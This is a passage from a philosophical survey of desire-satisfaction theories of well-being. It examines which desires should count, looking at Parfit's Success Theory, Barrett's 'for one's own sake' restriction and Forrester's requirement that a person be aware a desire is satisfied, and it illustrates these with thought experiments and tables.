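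Overvold's test may not help here. If you want your friend to have the slice, the test excludes that desire and you have made a sacrifice, as it seems you have. But you gave up the slice because you thought it was right and selfless, so perhaps you most want to act rightly and selflessly yourself. That desire requires your existence, so it counts. Heathwood concludes that we should look at how people desire such things rather than what they desire, and he counts only desires for things that genuinely attract us.

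Mariqueo-Russell would keep every desire and give up the assumption that we always do what we most want. He compares spending a day handing out dull but important leaflets about air pollution with spending it in the sunny park. The person who hands out the leaflets seems to frustrate stronger desires than she satisfies, and he thinks we should accept that she does. A weaker desire can sometimes move us more than a stronger one. If your craving for the pizza had a strength of 8 and your concern for your friend only 6, you could still have given up the slice, and you would have been worse off. Economists who derive the strengths of desires from choices can't accept this explanation, because on their view your choice shows that you wanted your friend to have the slice more than you wanted it yourself. The explanation also doesn't resolve the original case if your concern for your friend really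 was the stronger desire.

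## Should only desires about one's own life, or one's own aims, count?

Parfit's alternative to the existence restriction is the Success Theory, which counts only desires about a person's own life. He compares it with Preference-Hedonism, on which an experience is good for us to the extent that we want it while we are having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. A Preference-Hedonist can say that this was better for Freud, since he got the state of mind he preferred. But Preference-Hedonists count only preferences about features of our lives that we can detect by introspection, while Success Theorists count all our preferences about our own lives. Suppose a woman strongly wants not to be deceived, and someone deceives her so well that she never suspects it. On Preference-Hedonism this makes no difference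 to her, but on the Success Theory it makes her life worse.

The Success Theory therefore seems to give desire theorists the results they wanted, since it counts the businessman's desire not to be deceived and excludes the desire about the stranger. Parfit admits, though, that it may be unclear which desires the words "about our own lives" exclude.

### The exiled parent

In his first example, Parfit is an exile who can't communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. Unknown to him, an avalanche kills one of them. Parfit says that on the Success Theory this is not bad for him, because his desire was not really about his own life.

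In the second example, Parfit had tried to give his children a good start, with the right education, good habits and psychological strength. He is again an exile who will never learn what happens to them. One child's education makes him unemployable, another has a breakdown and another becomes a petty thief. These outcomes are partly the result of Parfit's mistakes as a parent. This time the theory implies that he has had a worse life, because one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent and he was not one.

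Parfit thinks the same is true if the children's lives go badly only after the exile is dead. Some Success Theorists would disagree, because they ignore the desires of the dead. But if asked, the exile would have said that he wanted it to be true even after his death that he was a successful parent. His death only ensures that he never finds out how his children's lives go, and he was never going to find out anyway. So if we think the exile's ignorance doesn't matter, we can't consistently say that his death does.

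These examples differ in two ways. The children's failures are partly the second exile's fault, whereas the avalanche is not the first exile's fault. Parfit also says that the second exile worked at raising his children, but mentions only a wish in describing the first. To separate fault from work, imagine an exile who raised his daughter with great care and made no serious mistakes. She dies in an avalanche at twenty. If fault is what matters, her death is not bad for him. But Parfit thought it defensible to say that a flood in Venice would be bad for someone who had spent fifty years trying to save the city, even though the flood would not be that person's fault. If a life goes worse when its main work comes to nothing, the daughter's death seems to make her father's life worse.

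A Success Theorist could reply that the careful father *was* a successful parent, and that his daughter was unlucky. That is right if being a successful parent means raising children well, but not if it means raising children whose lives go well. Counting only desires about his own life doesn't tell us which of these he wanted.

### Living in a world where the stranger is cured

Lukas argues that it is too easy to turn any desire into a desire about one's own life. Suppose that after talking to the stranger, Parfit forms a desire to live a life in a world where the stranger is cured, rather than a desire that the stranger be cured. This desire seems to be about his own life, so the Success Theory seems to imply that the cure benefits him after all. But anyone who thought the original desire irrelevant will surely think the same of the reworded one. Lukas expects some readers to call this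 a verbal trick. He replies that Success Theorists must explain what "about" means, and that he knows of no plausible explanation.

Parfit anticipated the problem. He imagines wanting his life to be one in which all his desires are fulfilled, whatever they are about. If that desire counted, the Success Theory would coincide with the unrestricted theory in his case. Similarly, the first exile could claim to want the life of someone whose children's lives go well. Parfit answers that these desires are not really about his own life. He compares their fulfillment to what philosophers call Cambridge changes. An object undergoes a Cambridge change whenever the set of statements true of it changes. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, he really changes. It also becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet on which one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. In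 the same way, when the stranger recovers, it becomes true of Parfit that he lives in a world where the stranger is cured, but nothing has happened to Parfit.

This is a good explanation of what is wrong with repackaged desires, and it also points to a weakness in the existence restriction. Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, credits Krister Bykvist with noticing that Overvold's test lets in desires to have trivial properties of this kind. For example, a desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars passes the test, because nobody can live in any universe without existing.

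However, the comparison does not give us a usable test. Suppose a desire is about my life only if satisfying or frustrating it would make a real change in me. Then the exile's desire to be a successful parent doesn't qualify, because his children go wrong years after he last saw them, perhaps after he has died, and this changes nothing in him. It only becomes true of him that his children turned out badly. The businessman's wife's hidden infidelity makes no real change in him either. Applied strictly, the test takes us back to Kagan's principle that every benefit must change a person's body or mind, which rules out the cases that distinguish the Success Theory from Preference-Hedonism. Parfit says only that the distinction he wants is *like* the one between real changes and Cambridge changes, so he isn't committed to the strict test. But we still need to know which relations to the rest of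 the world belong to a person's life.

A defender could try excluding desires whose object splits into a fact about the person and a separate fact about something else. "I live in a world where the stranger is cured" splits into "I am alive" and "the stranger is cured". "I have children whose lives go well" splits too. "I am a successful parent" does not split into "I am a parent" and "my children do well", because my children might do well in spite of me. This proposal gives the same verdicts as Parfit on both exiles, and it still counts the desire not to be deceived.

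It has trouble with the author in a repressive country who wants others in his field to read his book. Forrester takes this desire to be about the author's own life, and most people would probably agree. But the desire splits into "I wrote this book" and "people in my field read it". We could say that the author really wants to be a writer with readers, but the exile rephrased his desire in the same way when he said that he wanted to be someone whose children flourish.

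Forrester thinks that any definition of the condition will leave borderline desires, and that Success Theorists will have to say how satisfying them affects a person's welfare. They could reasonably reply that borderline desires count in part, but they would then need some measure of how far a desire is about someone's life, and Parfit's examples don't supply one.

### When your team wins

Heathwood uses his example of sports fans against the Success Theory too. Wanting their team to win can be an important part of who fans are, but the players win the match, not the fans, so a Success Theorist has to say that satisfying this desire does the fans no good. Heathwood points out that any hedonist would count the *pleasure* a fan takes in the victory, and he sees no reason why a desire theorist should refuse to count the satisfied desire.

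A Success Theorist can resist the comparison. The fan's pleasure is part of the fan's life whatever it is about, so a hedonist has a reason to count it that does not apply to a goal scored in another city. The Success Theorist can also count the fan's desire to enjoy the match. The disagreement is about whether the victory itself benefits the fan beyond the enjoyment.

In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) supposes that he greatly admires a woman and wants her struggles to end in success and happiness. His desire is well informed, and might even grow stronger if he knew more about her. Yet he thinks her fate makes no difference to the quality of his life if he has no other connection with her.

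Many fans know the players no better than Scanlon knows this woman. If we still think that a victory benefits a fan, we need a connection that Scanlon lacks. An obvious candidate is that the fan has organised years of weekends and friendships around the team. But this concerns the role that her desire plays in her life, not what she desires, which suggests that the Success Theory is wrong to judge a desire's relevance by its content.

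### Central ends and a distant star

Griffin makes a similar suggestion in a passage that Lukas quotes. He wants the stranger on the train to succeed, but that desire never becomes one of his aims, whereas his children's prospering is a central end, "on the achievement of which the success of my life will turn". On this view, a desire about his children's lives can count toward his own welfare. Griffin should therefore disagree with Parfit about the avalanche, at least if the exile had made his children's prospering one of his central ends.

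In Scanlon's best-known example, a distant star is made of the elements he would like it to be made of, and he says this does not seem to make his life better. But he makes an exception for an astronomer whose life's work is a theory that the star's composition would confirm or refute. The star is as far from the astronomer as from everyone else, but its composition determines whether decades of work succeeded. According to Lukas, Scanlon later made the point more general: when something becomes one of a person's rational aims, it thereby affects how that person's life goes.

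The astronomer presumably wants the star to contain a lot of iron and also wants his theory to be right. To see which desire matters to his welfare, imagine a colleague who has studied the same star for as long. Her theory is compatible with any amount of iron, but she happens to hope that there is a lot. If there is, she seems no better off. So the iron matters to the astronomer's welfare only because his theory depends on it. A Success Theorist could accept this, since wanting one's own theory to be right is plausibly a desire about one's own life.

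To use central ends as a limit, we need a way to tell them apart from other desires. Lukas shows that the strength of a desire isn't enough to distinguish them. He intensely wants to keep his job and also intensely wants the earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days. Keeping his job is one of his central ends, but the earth's orbit isn't an end of his at all, because he isn't trying to do anything about it. Lukas thinks it more promising to say that central ends are things we want intensely and act to bring about.

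But if only central ends counted, a desire theory would fail to explain many of the cases it was meant to explain. The businessman wanted his wife to be faithful, but he may never have acted on this desire, because it never occurred to him that he needed to. The novelist's desire for her colleagues' respect would count only if she had worked for it, yet their contempt seems bad for her whether or not she had.

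In his contribution to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), Griffin later suggested a different way to exclude remote desires, using a list of things that make a life better, such as happiness, knowledge, accomplishment and deep personal relations. Any decent person wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but their flourishing doesn't make our lives better, because it doesn't fall under anything on the list. The list can include the astronomer's accomplishment without including everything he wants. But accomplishment belongs on the list because it makes a life better, not simply because someone wants it, so this solution gives up the desire theory.

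### Achievements and windfalls

Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, examines the view that achieving a goal can benefit us beyond any good we get from the thing achieved or from pursuing it. On this view, to have something as a goal you must not only want it but also intend to bring it about through your own efforts. You can want an immortal soul, for example, but you can't have one as a goal unless you think there is something you can do to get it. You achieve the goal only if your efforts help bring it about. Suppose you start a company to get rich, but it goes bankrupt, and then an uncle dies and leaves you millions. Portmore calls this a windfall rather than an achievement, even though you have what you were striving for.

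A desire theorist could say instead that only desires for things we intend to bring about count. Portmore points out that this differs from the achievement view, because your desire to be rich would count even if your uncle satisfied it. On the achievement view, what you did matters as well as what you wanted.

To show why this might be right, Portmore describes two men, Abe and Bert, who have the same goal and want it equally badly. They will learn in a little over a year whether they have succeeded. Abe reasonably believes he can succeed only by pressing a button on his TV remote once this evening, while Bert reasonably believes he can succeed only by pressing a button constantly for an hour every day for a year. Both do so. Portmore thinks Bert has more to gain from success, because he has invested more in it.

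Lukas agrees that achieving central ends is generally better for us than getting things we merely want, but he thinks the unrestricted theory can explain this. We usually want our central ends more, and in pursuing them we form many other desires that we satisfy along the way. Neither explanation works for Abe and Bert. They want the goal equally, and Bert's smaller satisfactions, one for each day he presses the button, come whether or not he succeeds, so they can't explain why *success* would be worth more to him. A defender of the unrestricted theory could reply that we are imagining how disappointed Bert would be if he failed. Portmore acknowledges that some people won't share his intuition.

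If investment does matter, we need a way to measure it. Portmore reports that Simon Keller measures it by effort, so that the more productive effort we put into achieving a goal, the more the achievement benefits us. Portmore thinks this can't be right. Suppose you are choosing between reading all of Hemingway and all of Tolstoy, and the two are equally long and equally rewarding. Hemingway's works fill more volumes, and the library lends only five at a time, so reading them takes more trips. On Keller's view, the extra trips are a reason to choose Hemingway.

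Portmore instead measures investment by how much of our own welfare we knowingly gave up for the goal. He thinks that when we get the result we made a sacrifice for, the fact that the sacrifice was not in vain is itself good for us. If Portmore is right, the man who spent fifty years on Venice gains something from its survival that a well-wisher does not, provided those years were a sacrifice. But if he enjoyed every minute and had nothing better to do, he sacrificed nothing, and it would be surprising if the survival of Venice therefore mattered less to him.

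### Commitment by degrees

Von Kriegstein thinks it is a mistake to search for a boundary between relevant and irrelevant desires. Any desire theorist needs to say how much each satisfied desire benefits us. If we had the right scale for this, he argues, the irrelevant desires would be those that score zero.

He proposes two scales. The first applies when you want something and don't believe it has happened. It measures your commitment, meaning how much you are doing, or have resolved to do, to bring it about. The second applies when you believe it has happened, and measures how much pleasure you take in it. On both scales, what you want must actually be the case. He illustrates them with five ways the story of the sick stranger could continue after he forms the desire that the stranger recover. The stranger recovers in all five.

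| What he does and learns | How much the recovery affects his welfare |
|---|---|
| He never thinks of the stranger again | Not at all |
| He reads of the recovery in the local news and is mildly pleased | Somewhat |
| He secretly gives money towards the medical bills, and never learns of the recovery | Somewhat |
| He starts a research foundation and gives it most of his time, and never learns of the recovery | More |
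| He does the same, learns of the recovery and is elated | Very much |

The proposal can accommodate Forrester's borderline desires because it draws no sharp boundary between desires that count and desires that don't. It can also account for sports fans. Von Kriegstein says he takes much more pleasure in Germany's victory in the 2014 World Cup than in the rise in life expectancy over the past century, although he thinks the latter is far more valuable. So on his view, the victory benefits him more.

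A person can be committed to an outcome that comes about without having achieved it. Suppose his foundation finds nothing useful and the stranger recovers spontaneously. On von Kriegstein's account, he still benefits, because he was committed to something that came about. On Keller's and Portmore's accounts, he has achieved nothing.

Von Kriegstein considers the objection that we can't be committed to things we are powerless to affect. Suppose your friend has an incurable disease. You believe you can do nothing about it, so you have no commitment to curing her, but you do plan to buy some jeans next week. Yet her recovery surely matters more to your welfare than the jeans. He replies that her illness makes you deeply unhappy, which counts against your welfare on the scale of pleasure. This reply works while you know she is ill. But suppose you lose touch, and she then recovers. Since you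 have no belief about whether she is well, the scale of commitment applies, and you still score zero on it. Her recovery would then benefit you no more than a forgotten stranger's would. Parfit's exile is in the same position with his children.

### The would-be doctor and the physicist

Lukas argues that making something a central end can't turn an irrelevant desire into a relevant one. In his example, a would-be doctor dies while enrolling in medical school, but his encouraging words later save the stranger. Lukas points out that, as in the original case, the would-be doctor never learns of the cure, and it doesn't affect anything he does, thinks or feels.

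Keller and Portmore can accept that the would-be doctor achieved his goal, since his words helped bring about the cure. But he spent only a few days on it, so they can say he gained very little. The story is harder for von Kriegstein, because resolving to do something is a form of commitment, and this man had resolved to devote his career to the stranger's recovery.

The story would better test whether investment matters if the man had lived longer. Suppose he qualifies as a doctor, spends thirty miserable years developing a treatment, and dies a month before it cures the stranger. He would then be much like Feinberg's Judy, except that her life's work collapses and his succeeds. Lukas himself finds it plausible that the collapse made Judy's life worse. Someone who agrees has a reason to say that the cure made the doctor's life better, and can still deny that Parfit benefited from a cure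 he only wished for.

Forrester objected to von Kriegstein's scale of commitment with the example of the physicist who tries to make the number of atoms in the universe prime. If the number is prime by chance, requiring an achievement would avoid the implication that the physicist benefits greatly, because his experiments did not make it prime.

But suppose one of the experiments did make the number prime, so the physicist achieved a lifelong goal without knowing it. Portmore reports that Keller counts the achievement of any goal, whether or not it is worth achieving, so on Keller's view the physicist has gained a lot. Scanlon counts only rational goals, and could deny that this is one. That verdict seems more plausible, but it depends on a judgment about what is worth pursuing, and desire theorists hoped to explain welfare without such a judgment.

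Forrester would say that the physicist gains nothing because he doesn't know he succeeded. He would have to say the same of Scanlon's astronomer if nobody measured the star's composition until after the astronomer's death. The astronomer's life looks more successful if the theory was right, and it is hard to feel the same about the physicist. Since neither ever knows, ignorance can't explain the difference. More likely, we see a difference because we think understanding a star is worth a lifetime's work and making a number prime is not.

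Investment also can't distinguish between people who make the same effort for different reasons. Von Kriegstein reports Dale Dorsey's example of someone who wants to spend their life helping to vaccinate children in the world's poorest villages. For one person this might be the goal on which the success of their life depends, while another might regard it as a sacrifice they morally ought to make. Dorsey concludes that what a desire is about can't settle whether it is relevant to welfare. Bykvist's view suggests the reply that the first person wants to be involved in the work, while the second wants only that the children be vaccinated. Von Kriegstein doubts that this reply will work in every case.

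But the example is also a problem for von Kriegstein. If both people work equally hard for equally long, they are equally committed. He could say that the first enjoys the work more, but we can suppose that both find it exhausting and that neither ever hears how the children fared. His scales then imply that the children's good health benefits both people equally. Anyone who thinks the first person gains more has to ask for whose sake each of them wanted the children to be healthy.

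## Should only what a person wants for their own sake count?

Barrett can distinguish the two people who vaccinate children, although they want the same thing and work equally hard for it. He holds that a desire has both an object, which is what the person wants, and a target, which is the one for whose sake the person wants it. On his view, something is good for a person to the extent that they intrinsically want it for their own sake. The children's health therefore benefits the first vaccinator if she wants it partly for her own sake, but it doesn't benefit the second if he wants it only for the children's sake.

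Barrett doesn't claim much originality for this idea. He suspects that many people who encountered the scope problem thought of it but didn't pursue it, because it looks ad hoc, incomplete or circular.

### A fourth place in the desire relation

Philosophers usually treat desire as a three-part relation, D(A, x, s), in which an agent A wants a proposition x to be true with strength s. When Angela wants orange juice, x is the proposition that she drinks orange juice. Barrett adds the target t, which gives D(A, x, s, t). A and t are often the same person, but they need not be.

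He answers the charge that the extra place is ad hoc by arguing for it without mentioning welfare. In his example, a woman who is up for a prestigious award accuses her father of wanting her to win for his sake rather than for hers. We understand the accusation, but whether or not it is true, the agent is the father, the object is that his daughter wins, and the strength can be the same. The three-place relation therefore leaves out what she is accusing him of. The Success Theory can't capture it by asking what the desire is about, because her father wants her to win in either case.

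A person can also want something for more than one person's sake. Suppose you and a partner will share the credit for a project equally. You may want it to succeed only for your own sake, only for your partner's, or strongly for one and weakly for the other. Some desires may be for no one's sake, since someone can want there to be beauty in the world without wanting it for anyone.

A sceptic could say that the father's possible desires differ only in the further desires they serve. Perhaps a selfish father wants the award only as a means to the warm glow of vicarious success, and an unselfish one wants it only as a means to his daughter's own warm glow. Barrett grants that this may explain the award case, but he thinks it fails for intrinsic desires. Suppose a friend's child is in danger and you want the child to be safe, not as a means to anything else. You could want this for the child's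 sake, for your friend's sake, or for nobody's in particular.

Barrett distinguishes two senses of "for the sake of". We want one *state of affairs* for the sake of another when it is a means to the other, but when we want something for the sake of a *person*, we may still want it in itself. So on Barrett's view, you can want the child to be safe for your friend's sake without wanting it as a means to your friend's happiness, though the two may sound alike.

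### Sidgwick and Darwall

Henry Sidgwick considered a similar restriction in the nineteenth century. In *Methods of Ethics*, he asks whether "good" simply means whatever a person desires. To simplify the question, he considers only what a person desires for itself, not as a means, and only what he desires for himself, "not benevolently for others". The first limit is the usual restriction to intrinsic desires, and the second is close to Barrett's. Because what we desire may disappoint us when we get it, Sidgwick didn't conclude that getting such things is always good for us. But he kept a version of the second limit in one of his definitions of a person's ultimate good, as what that person would want if they were fully reasonable and took only their own existence into account.

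Darwall (2002) offers a closer precedent in *Welfare and Rational Care*. He argues that when we care for someone, we desire that person's good, and the person is an "indirect" object of the desire. To show what this adds, he imagines someone who comes to want another person's welfare through mere association, as Mill thought people come to want wealth for itself. If the other person suffers, the one who merely wants her to do well will be frustrated, while someone who cares for her will be sad on her behalf.

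Darwall holds that what is good for a person is what anyone who cared for her ought to want for her sake. Barrett looks instead to what she actually wants for her own sake. The two theories can differ when a person is depressed. Darwall describes a man who prefers isolation and sleep, though he knows he might enjoy going out with friends and benefit more from it. The man asks why that matters, since he doesn't think he is worth caring for. On Darwall's theory, going out can still be good for him, because anyone who cared for him ought to want it for his sake. But if he now wants almost nothing for his own sake, Barrett's theory seems to imply that almost nothing can be good for him.

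A defender could borrow Heathwood's answer about Alice at the disco and appeal to the desires the man would have once he was out. That helps if the evening would revive his concern for himself, but not if he would enjoy the company while still thinking he didn't matter, and so wanting none of it for his own sake.

### Strangers, sacrifices and children

Parfit presumably wanted the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so Barrett's theory implies that the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, whether or not he hears of it. The same goes for someone who wants the war in Ukraine to end for the sake of the people living through it.

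The theory also deals well with sacrifice. Overvold's father was a problem for Heathwood's way of adding up satisfactions because, if his desire for his sons' education had a strength of 60, dying scored 55 and living only 40. Suppose he wanted their education entirely for their sake and everything else in the calculation for his own. The 60 then no longer counts, so dying scores −5 and living scores 100. He gives up 105, however much he cares about his sons. If 10 of the 60 was for his own sake, dying scores 10 − 5 = 5 and living scores 100 − 10 = 90, so he still gives up 85. Giving your friend the last slice of pizza also counts as a sacrifice. You crave it for your own sake with a strength of 6 and want your friend to have it for your friend's sake, so giving it up scores −6 and eating it would have scored 6.

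People sometimes want to act well for their own sake, but not always. If the witness who testifies against the gang wants to do her duty for other people's sake, or for no one's in particular, doing it does not add to her welfare. But Barrett thinks someone can also want to be morally upright for her own sake, and that succeeding then benefits her as any other personal project would. This suggests an answer to Appel's doubt about George, who cuts down the cherry tree and owns up: whether his honesty benefits him depends on whether he wants it for his own sake.

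Barrett thinks a close relationship, such as with a child or partner, leads us to want the other person's life to go well for our own sake as well as for theirs. If so, the avalanche that kills the exile's child is bad for the exile, although Parfit said that the Success Theory implies otherwise. Most parents would probably agree with Barrett about the avalanche, but his explanation is less clearly right, because he attributes the harm to what the exile wants for his own sake rather than for the child's.

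Rønnow-Rasmussen's *For Kevin's Sake* describes a father in a boat who can save only one of two drowning children, one of whom is his son. An old friend watching from nearby might want the son to survive for the father's sake, but it would be alarming if the father wanted this only for his own sake. Rønnow-Rasmussen concludes that the father has a reason to want the rescue for his own sake, but that his reason to want it for his son's sake plausibly outweighs it.

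Suppose the father wants his son to live only for his son's sake. The friend would still think the rescue had spared the father a terrible loss. On Barrett's theory, the son's survival is not in itself good for the father, although it may bring him other things he wants for himself, such as his son's company. The theory also implies that a father whose love was more selfish would gain more from the same rescue, which is hard to believe. This suggests that the benefit to the father depends on how close he is to his son, not on whether he wants the rescue for himself.

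### Wanting the stranger cured for one's own sake

Suppose you meet the stranger on the train and want him to recover for *your* sake. Barrett's theory implies that his recovery benefits you, which may seem as implausible as saying that it benefited Parfit.

Barrett first replies that this isn't implausible if the desire is psychologically realistic. A parent might tell a child who doesn't care about safety to wear a helmet for the parent's sake. We don't normally form such desires about strangers, but perhaps you immediately felt that this one was a kindred spirit. The stranger's recovery may then make you better off, just as a relative's would.

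Someone could insist on a version in which you feel no connection with the stranger at all. Barrett admits that his intuitions about this version are indecisive. If the recovery does you no good, he says, that is because the desire is pointless, like the desire to have exactly 92 friends. The case then belongs to the separate problem of worthless desires, and he can use any of the standard solutions to it. Perhaps we shouldn't trust our intuitions about people with very unusual desires. Or perhaps only informed desires count, or only desires that people can justify with reasons.

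This reply is harder to defend than it appears. Even if we distrust our intuitions, the theory still implies that you benefit. Full information need not change your desire, because you haven't made a mistake about the facts. Requiring a reason for the desire looks more promising, but the stranger's recovery is clearly worth wanting, and it only seems pointless to want it *for your own sake*. We would therefore need to know which things it makes sense to want for our own sake, and the obvious answer is the things that would be good for us. A desire theorist can't give that answer without assuming what the theory was supposed to explain. Barrett could say that an attachment to someone gives us a reason to want things for them for our own sake. But then our attachments would help determine which desires count, and we would need an account of attachments too.

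### The charge of circularity

If wanting something for my own sake just means wanting it for my own good, then on this theory things are good for me when I want them for my own good. The theory would then be using the idea of welfare to explain welfare.

Darwall faced this problem before Barrett did. If caring for someone means wanting what is good for her, it is circular to explain her good as what we should want insofar as we care for her. Darwall answers that he doesn't need to define care, because it is a natural psychological kind that we can recognise by what it explains. We might say that someone wants a friend's good because she cares for him, but never the reverse. Critics reply that nobody could care deeply for someone without any wish that he fare well, so it is hard to explain care without using the idea of welfare. Rosati thinks the theory contains a deeply right insight but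 denies that it provides an analysis of welfare. Barrett thinks her objection may succeed against Darwall, given Darwall's other commitments, but that both forms of a similar objection to Barrett's own theory fail.

In its simplest form, the objection is that we can identify the desires a person has for their own sake only by asking which ones it is good for them to satisfy. Barrett replies that the target of a desire is a psychological fact, while what benefits someone is an evaluative fact. We can want something for a person's sake even if it does them no good, as parents may when they push a son into a career that makes him miserable.

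The more sophisticated form of the circularity objection holds that wanting something for your own sake means wanting it *as* something good for you, so the desire itself involves the idea of welfare. Barrett argues that even this would not make his theory circular. He compares it to a crude moral relativism on which an act is wrong if most people believe it is wrong. That may be a bad theory, but it explains wrongness by what people believe, not by wrongness itself. He concedes that such a theory of welfare might still be somehow deficient as an explanation.

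Barrett therefore also argues that we can want something for a person's sake without thinking it would increase that person's welfare. A parent might tell her debauched adult son that he is very well off, but that for his sake she wants him to be a good person, even if it makes him worse off. Similarly, Barrett might want, for a friend's sake, the friend's campaign for a local ordinance to succeed, although the friend wants the ordinance only for the sake of disadvantaged people. On Barrett's theory, the campaign's success would not add to the friend's welfare.

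The example of the parent is persuasive, but it raises a new problem. If she can want virtue for her child's sake while expecting it to make him worse off, she can surely want virtue for her own sake while expecting it to make her worse off. Barrett has to say that becoming virtuous would then add to her welfare in proportion to how much she wanted it. She may be wrong to expect that virtue would make her worse off. But if we can want something for another person's sake without wanting it for the sake of their welfare, we need a reason to think that getting what we want for our own sake always adds to our own welfare.

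### Does "sake" explain anything?

Barrett sees no need to explain what it is to want something for someone's sake, because he thinks it is a basic fact about desires that they have targets. He would adopt a deeper explanation if it did not make the theory circular, but he doubts that one exists. For example, we can't say that wanting something for Ann's sake is wanting something that logically requires Ann to exist, as Overvold's test might suggest. Anyone who wanted Ann to do her duty would then want it for her sake, but they might instead want it for the sake of the people she would help.

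Rønnow-Rasmussen concludes from a comparison of languages that "sake" has both an evaluative and a non-evaluative sense. The usual French and Spanish translations of "for his sake", *pour son bien* and *por su bien*, refer to his good, but the Swedish *för hans skull* does not. In the non-evaluative sense, to do something for Kevin's sake is to do it with Kevin as the final end and no ulterior purpose. Someone who looks after a noisy parrot only as a favour to its owner buys food for the parrot, but for the owner's sake. Barrett needs the non-evaluative sense, because the evaluative one brings back the threat of circularity.

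His restriction therefore does more than rename the desires we had already decided to count. We can often tell for whose sake the father wants his daughter to win before we ask what is good for either of them. For instance, if he lost interest in the award on learning that nobody would know she was his daughter, that would suggest he wanted her to win for his own sake.

The disputed cases are harder. A football fan might want her team to win for her own sake, for the players' sake or for nobody's, and she may not know which. The man who spent fifty years trying to save Venice may have wanted it to survive only because it is beautiful. If so, Barrett's theory implies that the flood is not in itself bad for him, though Parfit thought the opposite view defensible. We could insist that after fifty years he must have wanted Venice to survive partly for his own sake. But if our only evidence is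 that the flood seems bad for him, we are inferring the target of his desire from a judgment about his welfare, and we can't then use the target to explain that judgment.

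## Must a person know that a desire has been satisfied in order to benefit?

Forrester thinks the stranger's cure does Parfit no good because Parfit never finds out about it. This explanation doesn't depend on what Parfit wanted or for whose sake he wanted it. If Forrester is right, a desire theorist can count a fan's desire for her team to win and still deny that we benefit from events we never hear of. But philosophers have proposed several requirements of this kind, and some of them share a name.

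### Four requirements

Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, traces the phrase "experience requirement" to Griffin. Griffin uses it in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy for Sidgwick's view that nothing makes a life better unless it enters consciousness. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, uses it for the thesis that two people can't differ in welfare unless their experiences feel different. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. They might think that a friendship benefits you only if it enters your experience, but that a real friendship is better for you than an imitation that feels exactly the same.

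Desire theorists could adopt any of these requirements:

- **The desire is about the person's own experience.** This is what Parfit's Preference-Hedonism requires.
- **Its satisfaction affects the person's experience.** Wayne Sumner accepts a requirement of this kind, although he identifies welfare with a form of happiness rather than with satisfied desires.
- **The person believes that it is satisfied.** Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defends a theory on which this belief is both necessary and sufficient.
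- **The person is aware that it is satisfied.** This is Forrester's requirement. Awareness is a kind of knowledge, so nobody can be aware of something false.

To see how they come apart, suppose that the novelist wants her old teacher to admire her book.

| What happens | Does his admiration affect her experience? | Does she believe he admires it? | Is she aware that he does? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He admires it and tells nobody | No | No | No |
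| He admires it and secretly recommends it for a prize, which she enjoys winning | Yes | No | No |
| He dislikes it but sends her a flattering letter | No, because there is none | Yes | No |
| He admires it and tells nobody, but a friend forges a flattering letter from him | No | Yes | No |
| He admires it and tells her | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Preference-Hedonists don't count her desire in any of these versions, because she wants her teacher's admiration, not an experience. They count the pleasure she takes in the prize or the praise, if she wants to be having that experience. So the three versions in which she reads or hears the praise are equally good for her, provided they feel the same.

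### Forrester's case for awareness

Forrester's first case is an author in a repressive country who never learns that his book has succeeded abroad. Forrester thinks the author gains nothing from this success. Many people think that he does benefit, or that hidden failures harm us, so Forrester's claim needs further support.

Forrester next imagines twins, Ann and Beth, who have exactly the same desires. Both want their town to refurbish its park, and the town is doing so, but only Ann is aware of it. He thinks Ann is better off and only an awareness requirement can explain why.

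But a simpler explanation is that Ann is pleased about the park. If both twins want to enjoy themselves, the unrestricted theory already implies that Ann is better off, because both have the park but only Ann has the pleasure. A better test would compare Beth with someone equally ignorant whose town is letting its park decay. Forrester has to say that they are equally well off. People who believe that unknown events can benefit us will say that Beth is slightly better off, and the example gives them no reason to change their minds.

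In Forrester's third and more powerful case, someone believes that all of their desires are frustrated, when in fact all are satisfied. This person is miserable every day, yet the unrestricted theory seems to imply that they are perfectly well off. Forrester accepts that we can be wrong about our own welfare, but not that we can be this wrong.

The case may be impossible as he describes it, because a miserable person presumably has a frustrated desire not to feel that way. Heathwood thinks nobody could be miserable or bored without some frustrated desires. But we can revise the example so that only the desire to feel better is frustrated. If that desire has a strength of 30 and the others have a combined strength of 100, the unrestricted theory gives the person a welfare of 70, which still seems much too high.

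This is a serious problem for the unrestricted theory, but it doesn't show that we must be aware of *every* benefit. Someone could hold that a life goes well overall only if it seems to go well to the person living it, but that unknown satisfactions still add something to a life that seems to go well. The author's life might then be better because of his readers abroad, but no number of unknown readers could make up for constant misery.

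### Wanting to know

Forrester also argues that people who reject the awareness requirement should not care whether they know their desires are satisfied. They should gladly accept a dollar to forget that they have everything they want, which seems absurd.

They have a reason to refuse the dollar, though, because people usually want to know how things have turned out. Hawkins says she would not enter the experience machine because she would no longer know what happened to the people she loves. She thinks wanting to know this is part of loving them, and she is fairly sure she would want to know whether or not it was good for her. If we count such desires, we might not need an awareness requirement. Perhaps Parfit's desire for the stranger's recovery is satisfied but his desire to know about it is frustrated, so he gains little or nothing overall.

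Forrester attributes a theory of this kind to Yu (2022) and replies by imagining two duplicates of Parfit in different worlds. Both want the number of atoms to be prime, and neither knows whether it is. It is prime only in the first duplicate's world.

| Strength of desire that the number be prime | Strength of desire to know | Welfare if it is prime | Welfare if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 − 10 = −9 | −1 − 10 = −11 |
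| 10 | 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | −10 − 1 = −11 |

When the desire to know is much stronger than the desire for the thing itself, the duplicates' lives are about equally good, and we could easily overlook the difference. When it is much weaker, the first duplicate is clearly better off, though Forrester thinks this duplicate should not be. Forrester believes that in most cases, and perhaps all, we care much more about the thing itself than about knowing of it.

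He adds a dilemma. If every desire necessarily comes with a desire to know that it is satisfied, that second desire must come with a third, and so on forever. If only some desires do, there could be creatures that never want to know such things. Forrester suggests that dogs may be like this. A dog may want its owner to be at home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog can't want to know that its desire is satisfied, because it has no concept of knowledge. Yet Forrester thinks it becomes better off only when it finds the owner.

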